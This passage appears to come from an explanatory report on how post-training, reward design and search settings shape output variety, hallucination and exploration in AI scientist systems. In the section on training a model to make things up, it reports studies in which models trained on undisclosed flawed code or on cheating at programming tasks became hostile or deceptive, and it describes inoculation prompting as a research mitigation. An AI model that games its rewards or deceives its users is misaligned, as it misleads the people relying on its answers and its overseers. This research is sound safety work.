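| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models, which Karouzos and colleagues consider the likely reason for its steep early loss of variety. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then learned from a wider range of sources, which restored some of that variety. Both versions ended with about the same low variety, so broader examples may delay the loss without preventing it.

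More varied wording can hide this loss. The Think version's stories used a wider range of words than the original model's, but their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. In general, the model's written reasoning didn't cause this narrowing. When Karouzos and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning first, its accuracy dropped on hard tasks and its variety did not recover.

They also estimated how much of the narrowing came from removing wrong answers by comparing the variety of all answers with the variety among correct ones. In a task with strict instructions to follow, 83 percent of the loss remained when they counted only correct answers. The figure was between 57 and 64 percent in mathematics, 38 percent on one set of programming problems and under 10 percent on another, although a measure of program structure showed more narrowing.

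Post-training raised single-answer accuracy on school mathematics problems from 56 percent in the original model to 93 percent in the Think version. A model acting as judge chose the post-trained models' stories over the original's in more than 97 percent of comparisons. The RL-Zero versions kept most of their variety but solved only 50 to 61 percent of the mathematics problems. The versions also differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the extra variety caused the lower accuracy.

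A model whose answers vary little can also repeat the same mistake. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, taking the most frequent of 16 answers gave worse results than taking a single answer, because the models kept repeating the misconception.

Other model families show a similar loss. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models before and after post-training. The stories were much less varied after post-training, and larger post-trained models generally produced less variety than smaller ones.

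### One attempt against hundreds

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such training teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. The paper compares models before and after training by the share of problems they solve at least once in a given number of attempts.

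The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percent at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

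For example, training might raise a model's success rate on problem A from 5 to 60 percent and lower it on problem B from 2 percent to zero. The average goes up, but the model can no longer solve B, however many times it tries.

A model can also reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read solutions to the hardest problems in a school mathematics set. The original model had answered 25 of these correctly, and for 24 of the 25 it had given at least one solution with valid reasoning. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the original's. This helped slightly but did not close the gap, so raising the temperature can't fully undo the narrowing.

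Later work qualifies these findings. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reward training looks better when the evaluation covers the reasoning as well as the final answer. It also cites a study in which longer, carefully controlled training expanded the range of problems a model could solve.

Cai and colleagues explain why standard training often fails to do this. A common method has the model attempt a problem several times and gives each attempt an "advantage", which determines how much training encourages or discourages it:

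advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ (standard deviation of rewards + ε)

ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The hardest problems, where new methods would help most, therefore contribute the least to training.

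Their remedy is to find problems a model rarely or never solves in 256 attempts, give it a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then resume training with rewards. They repeated this cycle three times with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Standard training lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points, while the new method raised it by 9.8. Because the teacher's solutions brought in outside ideas, the gain doesn't show that rewards alone can produce new methods. Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems a model could solve.

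An AI scientist system that can check hundreds of candidate proofs may do better with a model with more varied outputs, while one that gets a single attempt usually needs the model trained for accuracy.

### Rewarding variety

If a model narrows because only correctness earns a reward, developers can also reward answers that differ from the others. The simplest way is to add a bonus:

reward = correctness + λ × difference

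Suppose a common correct answer scores 1 for correctness and 0.1 for difference, while an unusual wrong answer scores 0 and 0.9. The total score is correctness plus λ times difference. When λ is 0.5, the correct answer totals 1.05 and the wrong one 0.45. When λ is 1.5, the wrong answer has the higher total, 1.35 to 1.15, so training would encourage errors.

Multiplying the two scores avoids this problem, because a wrong answer then always gets zero. But accuracy can still fall. If the common method always works but scores 0.1 for difference, it earns 0.1. An unusual method that works only half the time but scores 0.9 for difference earns 0.45 on average, so training would favour the less reliable method. This may be worthwhile if a program checks every result and the system needs only one success, but it would be a bad choice for an assistant that answers a chemist's factual questions.

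Diverse preference optimisation, which Jack Lanchantin and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses preference training instead. The developer samples many answers to a prompt, splits them into good and bad ones, and trains the model to prefer a rare good answer to a common bad one. In their experiments, story variety rose by 74.6 percent, with quality similar to that of standard training. The tasks were creative writing, where no answer is factually wrong, so the results are little evidence of how much accuracy the method might lose.

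The kind of reward affects how much variety a model keeps, even without a bonus for variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that in the RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3, rewards for following instructions preserved 99 percent of the original variety, while rewards for passing programming tests preserved 88 percent.

Pushing a model toward originality can also make its ideas less useful. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) describes a method that changes a model's parameters directly, without rewards, to produce more original answers. When the model was asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, usefulness ratings fell with the method. Even without it, the model's more original answers tended to be rated less useful (a correlation of −0.49). A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness was 15.2 percent higher with the method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

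### Why grading encourages guessing

Rewards and benchmarks can also encourage hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know the answer should always guess. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

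Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models that guess. Adding a few hallucination tests won't change much as long as most other tests reward guessing. Letting the model search for information reduces the number of questions it can't answer, but when the search fails, guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty.

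They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 points:

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score for answering |
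|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 |
| 90% | 0.90 − 0.10 × 9 = 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.0 |
| 5% | 0.05 − 0.95 × 9 = −8.5 |

A model should therefore answer at 95 percent confidence and say "I don't know" at 80 percent. (At a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 3 points, not the 2 given in the paper.) Stating the threshold in the question lets the same model be cautious about a drug dose and freer with a quiz question.

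### Would credit for "I don't know" discourage conjectures?

Making a model more accurate could make it less original if the grader treats a conjecture as an answer. Suppose a chemist asks an AI research assistant which existing drug blocks a scarring protein, and the assistant's best candidate is a blood-pressure drug with a 5 percent chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the assistant should say "I don't know", and the chemist would never hear of the drug. Grading answers only as right or wrong would encourage the assistant to name the drug, but to present it as a fact rather than a conjecture.

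The assistant could instead offer the drug as a conjecture. A grader that deducts 9 points when a conjecture turns out wrong would train the model to withhold such ideas. A grader that gives conjectures zero, the same as "I don't know", would neither encourage nor discourage them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" don't cover every response, since models can also express doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking questions. They did not test how their proposal would affect conjectures.

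One alternative is to grade the confidence that a model states. Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed a reward of this kind in 2025:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. If the assistant names the blood-pressure drug and honestly gives it a 5 percent chance, its average reward is 0.0025. If it claims to be 95 percent sure of the same answer, its average reward is about −0.81. When the stated confidence equals the answer's probability p of being right, the average reward is p², which is never below zero, so the rule penalizes overconfidence but not unlikely answers given with honest confidence.

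But this reward doesn't favour unusual ideas either. A conventional candidate with a 20 percent chance would earn 0.04, or 16 times as much as the blood-pressure drug. A model trained only on it would learn to name the most likely candidate every time. Developers who want conjectures would have to ask for several candidates, or reward novelty separately.

### Training a model to make things up

A more drastic idea is to train a model to invent things in the hope that some of its inventions will be useful, but the training might affect more than the intended task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The original GPT-4o gave no such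 answers. The trained model also did worse on TruthfulQA.

Researchers at OpenAI trained models on incorrect advice in single fields, such as health or car maintenance, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Further training on a few hundred good answers reversed most of the change. The incorrect advice was harmful or misleading, so training a model to invent harmless hypotheses might not have this effect. Still, training a model to state invented findings as facts would teach it to mislead its users.

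How training examples present a behaviour strongly affects whether it spreads to other tasks. Betley and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same flawed code, but had the user ask for it for a computer security class. The resulting model did not give harmful answers to the unrelated questions. The spread therefore depended on whether the model was deceiving someone or doing what the user had asked.

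Daniel Tan and colleagues turned this into a general method called inoculation prompting. Developers add an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour during training, then remove the instruction when they use the model. The behaviour then appears much less often than after ordinary training on the same examples. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested a related approach on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become deceptive in other situations. When the researchers stated in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated on almost every task, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

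Inoculation limits the spread of a behaviour, but the model can still produce it, especially when a prompt resembles the one used in training. A safer set of examples for the research assistant would show users asking for untested ideas and the model giving ideas clearly labelled as untested. The assistant could then learn to propose the blood-pressure drug without learning to invent the 2019 study.

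## Search settings: how a system chooses what to try next

A developer can seek more unusual ideas without retraining the model. In many AI scientist systems, a separate program decides which earlier result the model builds on next. That program can steer the search toward rarely tried options without making the model less accurate. The best-documented cases come from evolutionary program search, in which a language model rewrites computer programs and an automatic scorer ranks them.

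### One cycle of evolutionary program search

Google DeepMind built an early system of this kind, FunSearch, to look for better solutions to open problems. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, tried it on the cap set problem, where the goal is to pick as many points as possible on a grid with no three on a line. The grid has three positions along each axis, and lines can wrap around its edges. In two dimensions, the maximum is four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and mathematicians had not proved what the maximum is.

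The researchers supplied a short program that adds points one at a time, in order of priority, and skips any point that would complete a line. FunSearch evolved only the function that sets the priorities. Each cycle ran as follows:

1. FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands, which all start from the same simple program. It picks one island at random.
2. It draws two programs from that island as parents, favouring high scores and short code.
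3. It puts both parents into a prompt, the weaker one first, followed by the heading of a new version for the language model to complete.
4. Another program runs the new version and counts the points in the set it builds.
5. FunSearch discards versions that crash, run too long or produce an invalid set. It stores the others on the same island with their scores.
6. Every four hours, it clears the half of the islands whose best programs are weakest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island.

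FunSearch's language model had no special training on the problem. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a more capable one so that they could draw about a million samples, and they describe it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known, but only four of 140 runs found one that large. The many failed programs used computing time but misled nobody, because the result depends only on the set a program builds, not on what the model writes about it.

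A narrower search sometimes worked better. On a related problem, one program raised a lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the program and noticed that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then searched only among symmetric solutions, a much smaller space, and the bound rose to 2.2202.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general successor that pairs Gemini models with automated evaluators. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), by Terence Tao and three colleagues, describes the same basic loop, in which a generator mutates some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Tao and his colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026)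 reports that the system rediscovered most of the best-known constructions and improved several.

Other developers have since built open versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. People still provide much of the guidance, though. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

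### How strongly to favour the best result

When a search picks parents, a developer can decide how much a higher score should count. FunSearch uses this rule:

P(i) = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

Here s_i is the score of option i, and a smaller τ makes differences in score matter more. Suppose an island has three programs:

| τ | Program scoring 0.90 | Program scoring 0.85 | Program scoring 0.60 |
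|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 37% | 22% |

The same formula turns a language model's token scores into probabilities. A search uses it to choose among complete programs that have already run, so a high τ doesn't garble the text. It only makes the model spend more time improving programs that currently look mediocre.

FunSearch changes τ as an island fills up:

τ = T₀ × (1 − (n mod N) / N)

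where n is the number of programs on the island and "n mod N" is the remainder after dividing n by N. With T₀ = 0.5 and N = 1,000, an empty island would have τ = 0.5, and one with 900 programs would have τ = 0.05. The search would therefore move from the lower row of the table to the upper one, concentrating more and more on its best programs. At 1,000 programs τ would jump back to 0.5 and the cycle would start again. FunSearch also applies the rule to groups of programs that get identical scores on every test input, so that a hundred versions of one solution count once.

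ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, also considers how often the search has already used a program. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, give each possible parent the weight

w = σ(λ × (score − median score)) × 1 / (1 + children)

The function σ maps its input to the range from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much a high score helps. A program with the median score has a first factor of 0.5, and if it has no children yet, its weight is also 0.5. A much better program might have a first factor of 0.9, but after eight children its weight is 0.1.

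Lange and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones on a geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Always developing the best program gave quick early gains and then stalled, while always returning to the original program did worst. The weighted rule kept finding better solutions. With all its features, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution within 150 evaluations, whereas earlier systems typically needed thousands.

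### Keeping the alternatives alive

Islands protect variety because a successful program can't immediately take over all of them. In ShinkaEvolve, programs sometimes migrate between islands, but each island's best program has to stay, which helps keep the islands distinct.

A method called MAP-Elites preserves variety within an island. *RankEvolve* (2026) describes a system for evolving document-search algorithms in which each island has a grid. The grid sorts programs by the length of their code and by how much it differs from the rest of the population. A new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or if the program already there has a lower score. A long program scoring 0.6 can survive alongside a short one scoring 0.9 because the two don't compete for the same cell.

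Searches can also reject near-duplicates before running them. ShinkaEvolve turns each new program into an embedding and compares it with the others on its island. If the similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model judges whether the difference is meaningful. On the circle problem, filtering by similarity helped a lot and the language model judge added little. The threshold still needs care, because two long programs that differ by one number may be almost identical as text yet behave very differently.

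*TurboEvolve* (2026) tries to avoid generating duplicates by requesting several distinct rewrites in one call, using the verbalized sampling method described earlier. It uses the stated probabilities only to encourage variety, not to choose the best rewrite.

### A bonus for rarely tried options

A low average score from four attempts is weaker evidence than the same average from eighty. One standard way to allow for this is to add a bonus that shrinks as an option receives more attempts:

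priority = average score + c × √(ln N / n)

N is the total number of attempts on all options, n is the number on this one, and c sets how much the search values uncertainty. Suppose a research assistant has run 100 computer simulations of possible treatments for liver scarring, with c = 0.5:

| Approach | Average score | Attempts | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives of a known drug | 0.80 | 80 | 0.12 | 0.92 |
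| Drugs that act on the immune system | 0.60 | 16 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 0.50 | 4 | 0.54 | 1.04 |

The assistant would try another blood-pressure drug next, even though that group has the lowest average. If three more attempts also averaged 0.50, that group's priority would drop to 0.91 and the assistant would go back to relatives of the known drug. Throughout the search, it can report honestly that blood-pressure drugs have done worst so far.

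ShinkaEvolve uses a version of this rule to choose which of several language models should write the next program. It credits a model only for improvements, and it counts an improvement of size x as eˣ − 1 before rescaling. An improvement of 1 counts as 1.7 and an improvement of 2 counts as 6.4, so the rule favours models with occasional large improvements over models with small, safe ones. Lange and colleagues found that this worked better than using all the models equally, but they describe the advantage as slight in one place and significant in another.

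### Telling a bad idea from bad code

Every rule so far relies on a score, which reflects both how good an idea is and how well it was executed. In machine learning research, an untuned version of a better method can easily score below a well-tuned version of a worse one. A search that uses only scores would then drop the better method.

Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, let a language model make this choice after reading the records. Their system, ARTS, stores every experiment in a tree, with its hypothesis, code, logs and score. It works in five steps:

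1. A reasoning model, OpenAI's o3, inspects earlier experiments and works out why they scored as they did.
2. It picks the experiment to build on, which need not be the one with the highest score.
3. It writes several hypotheses for the next step and gives each a probability.
4. A separate program draws one of them at random. Left to choose from its own list, the model tends to take the first.
5. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes the code and runs the experiment.

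ARTS has the model sample from its unlikely hypotheses deeper in the tree, where a line of work already has many refinements. Juneja and colleagues found that without such measures, the model mostly suggested small changes to the learning rate, which controls how fast a network trains.

On a task that involved classifying brain activity, an early network had an error of 0.557, and two attempts to improve it raised the error to 0.702 and 0.565. AIRA, a search method guided by scores, switched to different approaches at a similar point, and some of those attempts had errors of 4.08 and 9.43. ARTS's model inferred from the training logs that the networks needed more training, because the error was still falling when training stopped. It kept the approach and eventually reached an error of 0.467.

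Across 22 machine learning tasks with an eight-hour limit, ARTS did best on 16, and its average normalised score was 15.3 percent higher than the leading alternative's. Some of those 16 results were ties or close to it. In detecting ink in ancient scrolls, ARTS scored 0.551 and the evolutionary system MLEvolve scored 0.549, a gap much smaller than the variation between runs. ARTS also tended to trail for the first hour or two, so a developer with a short deadline might prefer a greedier search.

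The evidence that ARTS explores more widely depends on how one measures exploration. Juneja and colleagues labelled 111 steps by hand and judged that 45 percent of ARTS's steps opened a new line of inquiry, compared with 3 percent for AIRA and none for MLEvolve. But when a coding agent sorted all the hypotheses into eight broad kinds, ARTS covered 4.43 kinds per run and MLEvolve 4.05, a much smaller difference. Drawing from several hypotheses seemed to help. Without it, the normalised score on the brain-activity task fell from 0.81 to 0.51, on a scale where 0 is the starting program and 1 is the best human result.

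Results also depended on how accurately the system implemented its ideas. When Juneja and colleagues kept the same model proposing hypotheses and changed only the model writing the code, the normalised score on a language-modelling task ranged from 0.20 to 0.72. If a system implements ideas badly, its test results don't show which ideas are good, so a more reliable coding model makes wide exploration more useful.

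### Dividing belief by the number of attempts

Pro² Agent, from researchers at Google and Johns Hopkins University, keeps a list of problems that may be limiting performance, such as images too small to show fine detail. For each problem it lists possible solutions and gives each a belief between 0 and 1. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pro² Agent*, choose the next hypothesis by

priority = belief / (attempts + 1)

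A hypothesis with a belief of 0.8 gets a priority of 0.2 if its problem has already had three attempts. It ranks below a hypothesis with a belief of 0.3 whose problem has had none, because that one gets a priority of 0.3. The system counts attempts per problem rather than per hypothesis, so it can't keep returning to one problem by generating new solutions for it.

After each experiment, the belief rises if the improvement reached a target set in advance and falls if it didn't. Each experiment changes only one thing where possible, so the system can tell what caused the result. After this phase, a separate tree search with an exploration bonus tunes details such as the learning rate, and a reviewing model rejects any change to the main design.

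This rule may still leave very unlikely ideas untested. If the system's belief in the blood-pressure drug were only 0.05 and its belief in a conventional idea were 0.8, it would have to make 16 attempts on the conventional idea's problem before it ranked the drug first. Failed attempts would lower the 0.8 and shorten the wait, but a system with time for five experiments might still never test the drug.

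Chen and colleagues tested the agent on MLE-Bench, a set of 75 past machine learning competitions. It would have won a medal in 70.7 percent of them with 24 hours per task, equal to the best published result, and in 76.0 percent with 48 hours. Each figure comes from a single run, and the competing systems used different models and hardware. The agent was also better at avoiding poor results than at reaching the top. It won gold in 25.3 percent of the competitions with 48 hours, while an earlier system, MARS+, won gold in 33.8 percent with 24 hours and faster hardware.

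A controlled comparison on 22 of the tasks gives a better idea of what helped:

| Version of the agent | Tasks with a medal after 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Keeps track only of code and scores | 56.1% |
| Lists problems, without checking them against evidence | 77.3% |
| Lists problems with evidence, never updates the list | 83.3% |
| Full version | 89.4% |

Listing problems made the largest difference. The second row is also relevant to hallucination, because the agent in that version could not tell a well-supported diagnosis from one the model had only suggested. That version did about 12 percentage points worse than the full one. None of these comparisons changes the priority formula alone, so they don't show how much dividing by attempts contributes.

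### A researcher's taste as a search setting

Scores also don't measure which questions a scientist finds worth asking. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) recorded one researcher's preferences, such as which kinds of evidence are persuasive and which kinds of tuning are uninteresting, in a database that agents could consult. An earlier version of their system had drifted toward small refinements of its best result. They ran the new research loop once with the recorded preferences and once without them, on simulated four-legged robots that had to cross a room full of obstacles. The score was a success rate that gave more weight to crowded rooms.

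| | With recorded taste | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 45 | 34 |
| Completed experiments that contradicted their hypothesis | 20 of 27 | 19 of 27 |
| Best trained controller | 88.5 | 91.0 |
| Experiments on adapting a robot after training | 5 | 0 |

The taste didn't raise the scores, but it seemed to change which ideas the system tried, since only the version that consulted it tried adapting a robot's behaviour after training. One such experiment added a filter that slowed the robot when it was heading for an obstacle, and an already trained controller's score rose from 87.5 to 92.4. Zhang and colleagues chose the best of five filter settings using the same tests that produced the score, so 92.4 is probably a little high.

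The recorded taste also helped the system carry lessons between lines of work. Without it, seven of the eleven lines separately diagnosed the same problem, that the expert the robots were imitating never stepped sideways. One of the seven then acted on the diagnosis and produced the best trained controller in the study.

A different researcher operated each version, so the differences could come from the operators. The shared instructions also already contained much of the taste, including a requirement to state before each experiment what result would count against the hypothesis, which may be why neither version drifted. The study therefore can't show how a recorded taste would affect a loop without such rules.

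### Unusual detectors without a language model

Search can produce surprising results without a language model. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023) describes a program that designed instruments to measure tiny distortions of space from events such as colliding black holes. Existing detectors send laser light along arms several kilometres long and compare the returning beams. Ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, each with many continuous settings, such as how much light a mirror reflects.

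Krenn and colleagues turned the choice of layout into a matter of adjusting numbers. They defined a large grid of mirrors and beam splitters in which suitable settings make unneeded parts transparent, so that a single grid can represent many layouts. Their program, Urania, then worked as follows:

1. It filled a pool with thousands of mostly random designs.
2. It drew designs from the pool with probabilities that favoured better ones, using the same kind of rule as FunSearch.
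3. It added a little random noise to each and adjusted the settings step by step to improve its simulated sensitivity.
4. It replaced a design in the pool whenever it found a better version.
5. In parallel, it removed parts that had no effect on sensitivity and added the simpler designs to the pool.

After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Urania had found 50 designs that beat a planned upgrade of the LIGO detectors in the United States, each for a particular range of signals. The researchers had first optimised the planned detector's settings for each range, so the new designs' advantage must come from their different layouts. In the range expected for exploding stars, the best design could detect 3.8 times as many events.

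Most of the designs the researchers examined had a separate laser feeding each arm from the side, whereas the usual detector splits the light of one laser between two arms. One design used two 36-watt lasers in place of the planned detector's single 152-watt laser. Human designers had not chosen this arrangement, but Krenn and colleagues could explain afterwards why it works.

Urania makes no statements about the literature, so it cannot hallucinate them. It found the unusual layout because the search covered many possibilities and the simulator evaluated each one using the same physics. The results are still simulations, and the simulator needed safeguards. When the researchers calculated sensitivity at fewer than 100 frequencies, the search often produced designs that exploited the gaps between those frequencies.

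### Where search breaks down

Searches often settle too early on one kind of solution. *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard evolutionary search lost diversity on problems in chemistry, equation discovery and algorithm design. Its alternative, EvoDiverse, found better and more varied candidates with the same number of tests. *PACEvolve* (2026) instead backtracks to an earlier state when progress stalls. It also removes unsuccessful attempts from the history the model reads.

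The starting point can limit a search too. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to improve programs that another agent had written for ten programming contests. Scores rose by about 2.3 percent on average, but the new programs mostly stayed close to the old ones.

These systems waste much of their computing. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, each 100 steps long. In mathematics, the best program typically descended from the starting program through a chain of only six links, and most of the other attempts contributed nothing to the result. Some of this waste is unavoidable, because nobody can tell beforehand which branch will succeed. Repetition is harder to justify, and about 30 percent of the lines of code that the systems added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier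 in the run.

The systems also adjusted numbers more often than they made any other kind of edit, even though an edit was more likely to raise the score if it changed the program's overall structure, made it faster or brought in outside software. Pelleriti and colleagues point out that a final score doesn't show whether a program is a new algorithm, an old one with better settings, or one that has merely adapted to flaws in the scoring.

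Measures of variety don't solve this. A MAP-Elites grid that sorts programs by length and wording will keep two versions of the same method if one is longer, and it may discard an original method that lands in the same cell as a better-tuned conventional one. ARTS can identify such a method if its model correctly assesses why the method matters, but then the quality of the model's assessments limits the search.

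FunSearch also works best when a program can calculate a score quickly and the score rises with each small improvement. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded the search for mathematical proofs because it was unclear how to score a partly successful proof. A treatment for liver scarring is even harder to score, because a computer can rank candidate drugs by their predicted effects but can't measure whether they help patients.

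## Testing ideas: how the cost and accuracy of checks limit exploration

How boldly an AI scientist system can explore depends largely on the cost and accuracy of its checks, which may come from a proof checker, a program, a laboratory experiment or a reviewer. When checks are inexpensive and almost never pass a wrong idea, as is nearly true in mathematics, the system can try thousands of unlikely ideas and lose only computing time. When checks are slow, expensive or likely to pass wrong ideas, as they tend to be in much of biology, exploring that boldly can use up a laboratory's budget and fill its reports with false findings.

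### Proofs that a computer can check

In August 2026, an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model produced new results on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The main question in each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the tokens for all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. One result concerns groups, which describe sets of symmetries. Mathematicians had asked since 1999 whether every group can be approximated by shuffling a finite deck of cards, and Astra constructed a group that can't be.

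People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Lean's core program checks whether every step follows from earlier ones and accepts or rejects the proof as a whole. A proof may contain a placeholder, "sorry", for an unproved step. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the ten proofs contain no such placeholders.

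Nobody has to trust the model that wrote such a proof, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If the problem concerns all groups and the formal statement covers only finite ones, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The mathematician only has to check the statement once, however many proofs the model tries.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new, so a proof that someone has already published will pass. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had actually found solutions in existing papers that the catalogue's maintainer didn't know about.

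OpenAI released a much larger collection in October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results from about 4,000 problems, so more than 90 percent of the problems yielded nothing to publish. A laboratory would need a good reason to continue with that failure rate. It was acceptable here because each result took little computing, on average the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

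Only 42 percent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. Experts have to check proofs that are not formalized. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes an earlier attempt at ten research-level problems, notes that the correctness of such proofs is hard to establish without expert review. A model that can write many plausible proofs a day could easily overwhelm the few people able to check them.

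### Slow and noisy tests

Few other fields have a checker as good as Lean. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most checkers measure a proxy for correctness, such as whether code passes a limited set of tests or how a model trained to predict human ratings scores an answer, so they can accept wrong answers.

Zitnik and colleagues contrast mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Collins's lab, for example, produced millions of antibiotic designs but had only 24 of them made. Testing 10,000 conjectures would cost $10 at a tenth of a cent per check, but $5 million at $500 per assay.

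A biological test can also give the wrong answer. If the research assistant's blood-pressure drug reduces the scarring protein's activity in one assay, the drug may block the protein, or the cells in that dish may have been unhealthy. A false negative is also harmful because the laboratory may never test the drug again, whereas a system using a proof checker can try another proof after a rejection.

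### When most of the ideas that pass are wrong

Even a fairly accurate checker passes mostly false ideas if true ones are rare enough. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 conjectures, of which 1 percent are true, and the checker passes 90 percent of the true ones and 5 percent of the false ones. It then passes 90 of the 100 true conjectures and 495 of the 9,900 false ones. If the system reported all 585 as established findings, only about 15 percent of them would be true.

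In general,

share of passes that are true = p × t ÷ (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of conjectures that are true, t is the share of true ones that pass, and f is the share of false ones that pass. Now suppose a bolder setting produces more unusual conjectures and only 0.2 percent of them are true:

| True conjectures | False ones that pass | True passes | False passes | Share of passes that are true |
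|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 18 | 499 | 3.5% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 90 | 1 | 99% |
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 18 | 1 | 95% |

The bolder setting does most of its harm by reducing the number of true conjectures, and it raises the number of false passes only from 495 to 499. With the weaker checker, a scientist using the bolder setting would have to follow up about 29 passes to find one true idea, compared with about six or seven at the cautious setting. With the better checker, nearly every pass is true at either setting, so a laboratory can reasonably choose the bolder one even though it finds fewer true ideas per test. The bolder setting may also be worthwhile with the weaker checker if the unusual ideas that turn out to be true are valuable enough.

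A laboratory can compensate for a weak check by repeating it. If it retests the 585 conjectures that passed and the errors in the two rounds are independent, 81 true conjectures and about 25 false ones remain, so 77 percent of them are true. The second round adds only about 6 percent to the number of tests. At the bolder setting, a second round raises the share of true conjectures from 3.5 to 39 percent, and a third raises it to 92 percent.

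However, errors are often not independent. A compound that glows can give a false signal in an assay that measures light, and will do so again in a second round. Repeating the assay removes chance errors, but a laboratory needs a different kind of test to catch this error.

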